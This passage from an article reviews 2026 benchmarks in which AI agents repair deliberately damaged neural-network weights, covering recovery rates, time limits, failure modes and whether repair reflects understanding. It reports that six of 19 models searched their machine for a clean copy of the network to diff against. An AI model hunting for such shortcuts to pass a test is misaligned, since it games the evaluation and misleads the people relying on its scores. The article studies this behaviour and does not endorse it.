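| Model | Mean recovery | Problems solved | Recovery on image classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 80.0% | 72.6% | 96.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 49.0% | 34.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38.0% | 28.6% | 37.6% |
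| Claude Fable 5.2 | 33.1% | 21.4% | 43.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 27.7% | 28.6% | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 16.0% | 4.8% | 6.5% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 3.9% | 0% | 3.5% |

Most models recovered between 10% and 38%. No model released before September 2026 solved more than one problem, and eleven problems were not solved by any model. Repairs tended either to succeed almost completely or to achieve little. Of the 798 model-problem pairs, 78 reached a recovery of at least 95%, but only 34 fell between 60% and 95%. The bugs were designed to have this effect, since an agent can reverse them exactly if it identifies all of them but gains little if it misses any.

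The time limit held many agents back. The researchers reran three models on nine of the problems:

| Model | 5 minutes | 25 minutes | 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 11% | 25% | 83% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 28% | 50% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14% | 27% | 58% |

A low score in the main results may therefore mean only that an agent is slow. However, the two-hour runs also raised the limit on forward passes from 50 to 1,000, and Neon typically used 93, so the extra 95 minutes alone might not have been enough.

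### Undoing the right fix

Faro and colleagues concluded that finding the bugs is the easy part of the task. They counted a bug as found if the agent edited one of the modified weight tensors or correctly described a bug in a modified layer. Of the 19 models, 13 met this criterion in at least two thirds of their trials.

Counting how often agents name a modified layer is a generous measure. When an agent named a specific layer, a random layer of the same kind would have been a modified one 41% to 66% of the time, depending on the model. The agents beat these rates by only 4 to 26 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5.5 named a modified layer 84% of the time and GPT-6.2 Astra 85%, yet Sonnet solved about 4% of the problems and Astra 73%, so knowing roughly where to look does not explain the difference in their success.

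The most common failure was to edit a modified weight and then undo the edit. In 85% of these cases, the edit had brought no gain. Correctly fixing the first of the two bugs could be expected to achieve little, but the agents didn't know how many bugs there were. The researchers had also instructed them to keep an edit only if its gain was clearly larger than its standard error. This rule is sound for most experiments, but here following it meant discarding a correct first fix. Some of the failures therefore came from a conflict between the instructions and the design of the bugs, not from poor diagnosis.

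An agent needs some other reason to keep an edit that doesn't improve the score. In one problem, a text classifier was broken in two places, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both found the first bug. Fable dropped its fix when the score didn't change. Astra kept the fix because the repaired layers looked like the intact ones, and went on to solve the problem. Across all problems, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol kept about half of their edits that didn't improve the score, and most other models kept a quarter to a third.

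Agents also mistook symptoms for causes. Many proposed that the network's output was badly calibrated and needed refitting. This diagnosis was right at most 11% of the time, because bad output usually results from damage earlier in the network. Even GPT-6.2 Astra once spent 19 of its 25 minutes on a layer that only looked broken.

### What the agents knew in advance

The agents knew almost everything about the task and a good deal about the data. They received the architecture, the task, its metric, and a set of labelled development examples from the same distribution as the hidden ones. They also had the undamaged network's score, although they were told in their instructions that it came from a different network of the same design.

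Nobody told the agents that the weights had been changed, but the instructions asked them to find out what goes wrong inside the network, and the gap between the two scores showed how much there was to gain. The agents therefore had good reason to believe that a better set of weights existed. Every network in the benchmark was faulty, so it can't show whether an agent would leave a healthy one alone. In WeightBench, Marasini and colleagues also asked agents to tell impossible edits from hard ones, and the Claude models did no better than guessing.

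The least visible kind of knowledge is familiarity with healthy networks. Many image classifiers contain normalisation layers, which store the mean and variance that each channel of activations had during training. The planted bugs leave these numbers untouched, so an agent can compare them with what it measures now. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, divide each channel's measured variance by its stored one. If $r_c$ is this ratio for channel $c$, a layer's deviation is the median over its channels of

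$$\lvert \ln r_c \rvert .$$

The deviation is close to zero in a healthy network and rises to ln 2 (about 0.69) if the variance of every channel doubles. The fault probably lies at the first layer where the deviation jumps.

Li and colleagues tested how much such a reference helps. They planted faults that can occur when someone moves a vision model to a new system, such as inverted colours or flipped filters, and gave the models to Claude Opus 5.5. For a vision transformer, which stores no reference statistics, the agent repaired 4 of 12 faulty models and wrongly declared another 4 fault-free. When the researchers supplied statistics from the intact model, it repaired 8 of 12 and missed none.

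They also tested whether the job needs an agent. Knowing the types of fault and the agents' solutions, they wrote a script that repaired 30 of 48 segmentation and detection models, compared with the agent's 33. On five new types of fault that neither had been prepared for, the agent repaired all 15 models and the script only 4. The agent's advantage was that it didn't need to be told what kinds of fault to expect. It also repaired 8 of 9 faults in a privately retrained model with reordered channels, so this advantage didn't depend much on remembering public networks.

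Every problem in Bench the Weights would have been trivial for an agent with a clean copy of the network, because it could look for the weights that differ. Six of the 19 models searched their machine for a clean copy, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 46% of its trials. No copy was there, and these models tended to do worse in the trials in which they searched.

### Traces of how somebody made the fault

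An agent can also locate planted damage without learning anything about what the damaged part does. In *Weight-Space Programming for Vision-Language Model Repair*, Aluguvelly (2026) planted faults in two models that answer questions about pictures. The original weights had 16 bits of precision, but the files stored them as 32-bit numbers, so the last 16 bits of every weight were zero. Multiplying some weights by a constant filled those bits, just as multiplying whole-pound prices by 1.37 leaves odd pence, and this showed which weights had been altered.

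GPT-6 Astra detected this and used it to find the damage. On one model, its repairs raised accuracy from 38.5% to 83.9%, compared with 83.3% for the intact model. Aluguvelly then rounded the damaged weights back to 16 bits. The rounding left the damage in place and changed none of the model's test answers, but after Astra's repair attempts, accuracy was only 38.8%.

The bugs in Bench the Weights are probably less affected by this problem, since moving a weight or reversing its sign doesn't create a number with extra digits. In Aluguvelly's tests, Astra never corrected the rows whose signs he had reversed, and without a hint it didn't find swapped rows or columns.

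### Repair as evidence of understanding

Li and colleagues provide the best evidence that repair requires understanding. They graded each diagnosis before looking at the scores. A repair followed in 115 of 124 runs with a correct diagnosis, 8 of 25 with a partly correct one, and none of 13 with a wrong one.

Varam, Aminosharieh Najafi and Atienza (2026), in *Mixed Signals*, found the opposite in small networks that classify brain recordings. They created faults by swapping either a network's two outputs or the left and right electrodes. With 30 chances to check the network's accuracy after an edit, Claude Opus 5.5 restored that accuracy fully, but no model named the fault in more than 17% of runs. The agents kept whatever edits raised the score. With two classes, swapping the outputs reverses the sign of the logit difference, so any edit that reverses it back restores every label, even if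 the agent doesn't know why the sign was wrong.

Bugs that mask each other's effects make this kind of search much harder, because the score hardly changes until the last bug is fixed. Full recovery in Bench the Weights is therefore better evidence of a diagnosis than a restored score in the brain-recording experiment, but it is still evidence only about performance. Two classifiers that are both 71% accurate can agree on as few as 42% of images, if they never misclassify the same image. Exactly reversing the bugs would give nearly perfect agreement with the original classifier, but a repair that only restores the original score might not. Faro and colleagues don't report agreement.

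The size of an edit is also informative. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, trained small classifiers to screen radiotherapy requests against four written rules and planted flaws through the training data. Given the rules and the weights, Opus 5.5 named the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks and repaired all 16, changing a median of three parameters. Ordinary retraining on correctly labelled requests repaired all 18 without a diagnosis of the flaw, but changed nearly every parameter. Opus was much worse at recognising sound networks, and cleared only two of five without being pressed for an answer. Li and colleagues' agent edited none of 21 fault-free models.

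Even a targeted edit may not reveal the cause of a fault. Takehi and colleagues' agent raised a small language model's score on mathematics problems from 7.9% to 48.1% by removing an internal direction that made it repeat itself. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated the experiment with Opus 5.5, which raised the score from 6.7% to between 51% and 58%. Its edits acted only at the output, partly by making the choice of words more random. If two different changes have similar effects, the improvement can't show which mechanism was at fault.

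An exact repair also shows only that the agent understands how the damaged network differs from a healthy one, which is much less than the full mechanism. An agent can mend the digit classifier by working out which output belongs in which slot and which strokes are back to front, without knowing how the network tells a 4 from a 9. Jonas and Kording describe a stricter standard for understanding a part of the brain, which is to describe its inputs and outputs so accurately that a synthetic component could replace it. The hand-written curve detectors came closer to meeting that standard than any of these repairs.

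In *Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and Petersen (2026) studied a fault that nobody had planted in a network that classifies jets, the sprays of particles from collisions. Adding one very faint photon to a jet should change nothing, but with it the network recognised only 54% of W-boson jets, down from 80%. The researchers traced the flaw to training data from two sources, only one of which recorded such faint particles. The network had learned to treat a faint particle as a sign of that source. Restoring a single attention head to its normal output removed 58% of the photon's effect.

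They then asked agents to repair the network, without telling them where the flaw was. The table gives the median distance between the repaired network's predictions and the desired ones, where 1 is the distance before the repair:

| What the agent knew | Remaining error |
|---|---|
| That a faint particle changes the label | 0.33 |
| The desired prediction for any jet | 0.12 |
| The flaw, its origin and an exact rule for removing it | 0.08 |

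In a typical repair by an agent that could look up the desired predictions, the network recognised 79% of W jets despite the photon. The repair also worked for eight other types of jet and for a task the agent had never seen. But none of the edits acted mainly on the attention head that the researchers had identified. Most agents instead built a small detector for faint particles in an early layer and used it to hide those particles from the rest of the network, leaving the mechanism that had reacted to them largely unchanged.
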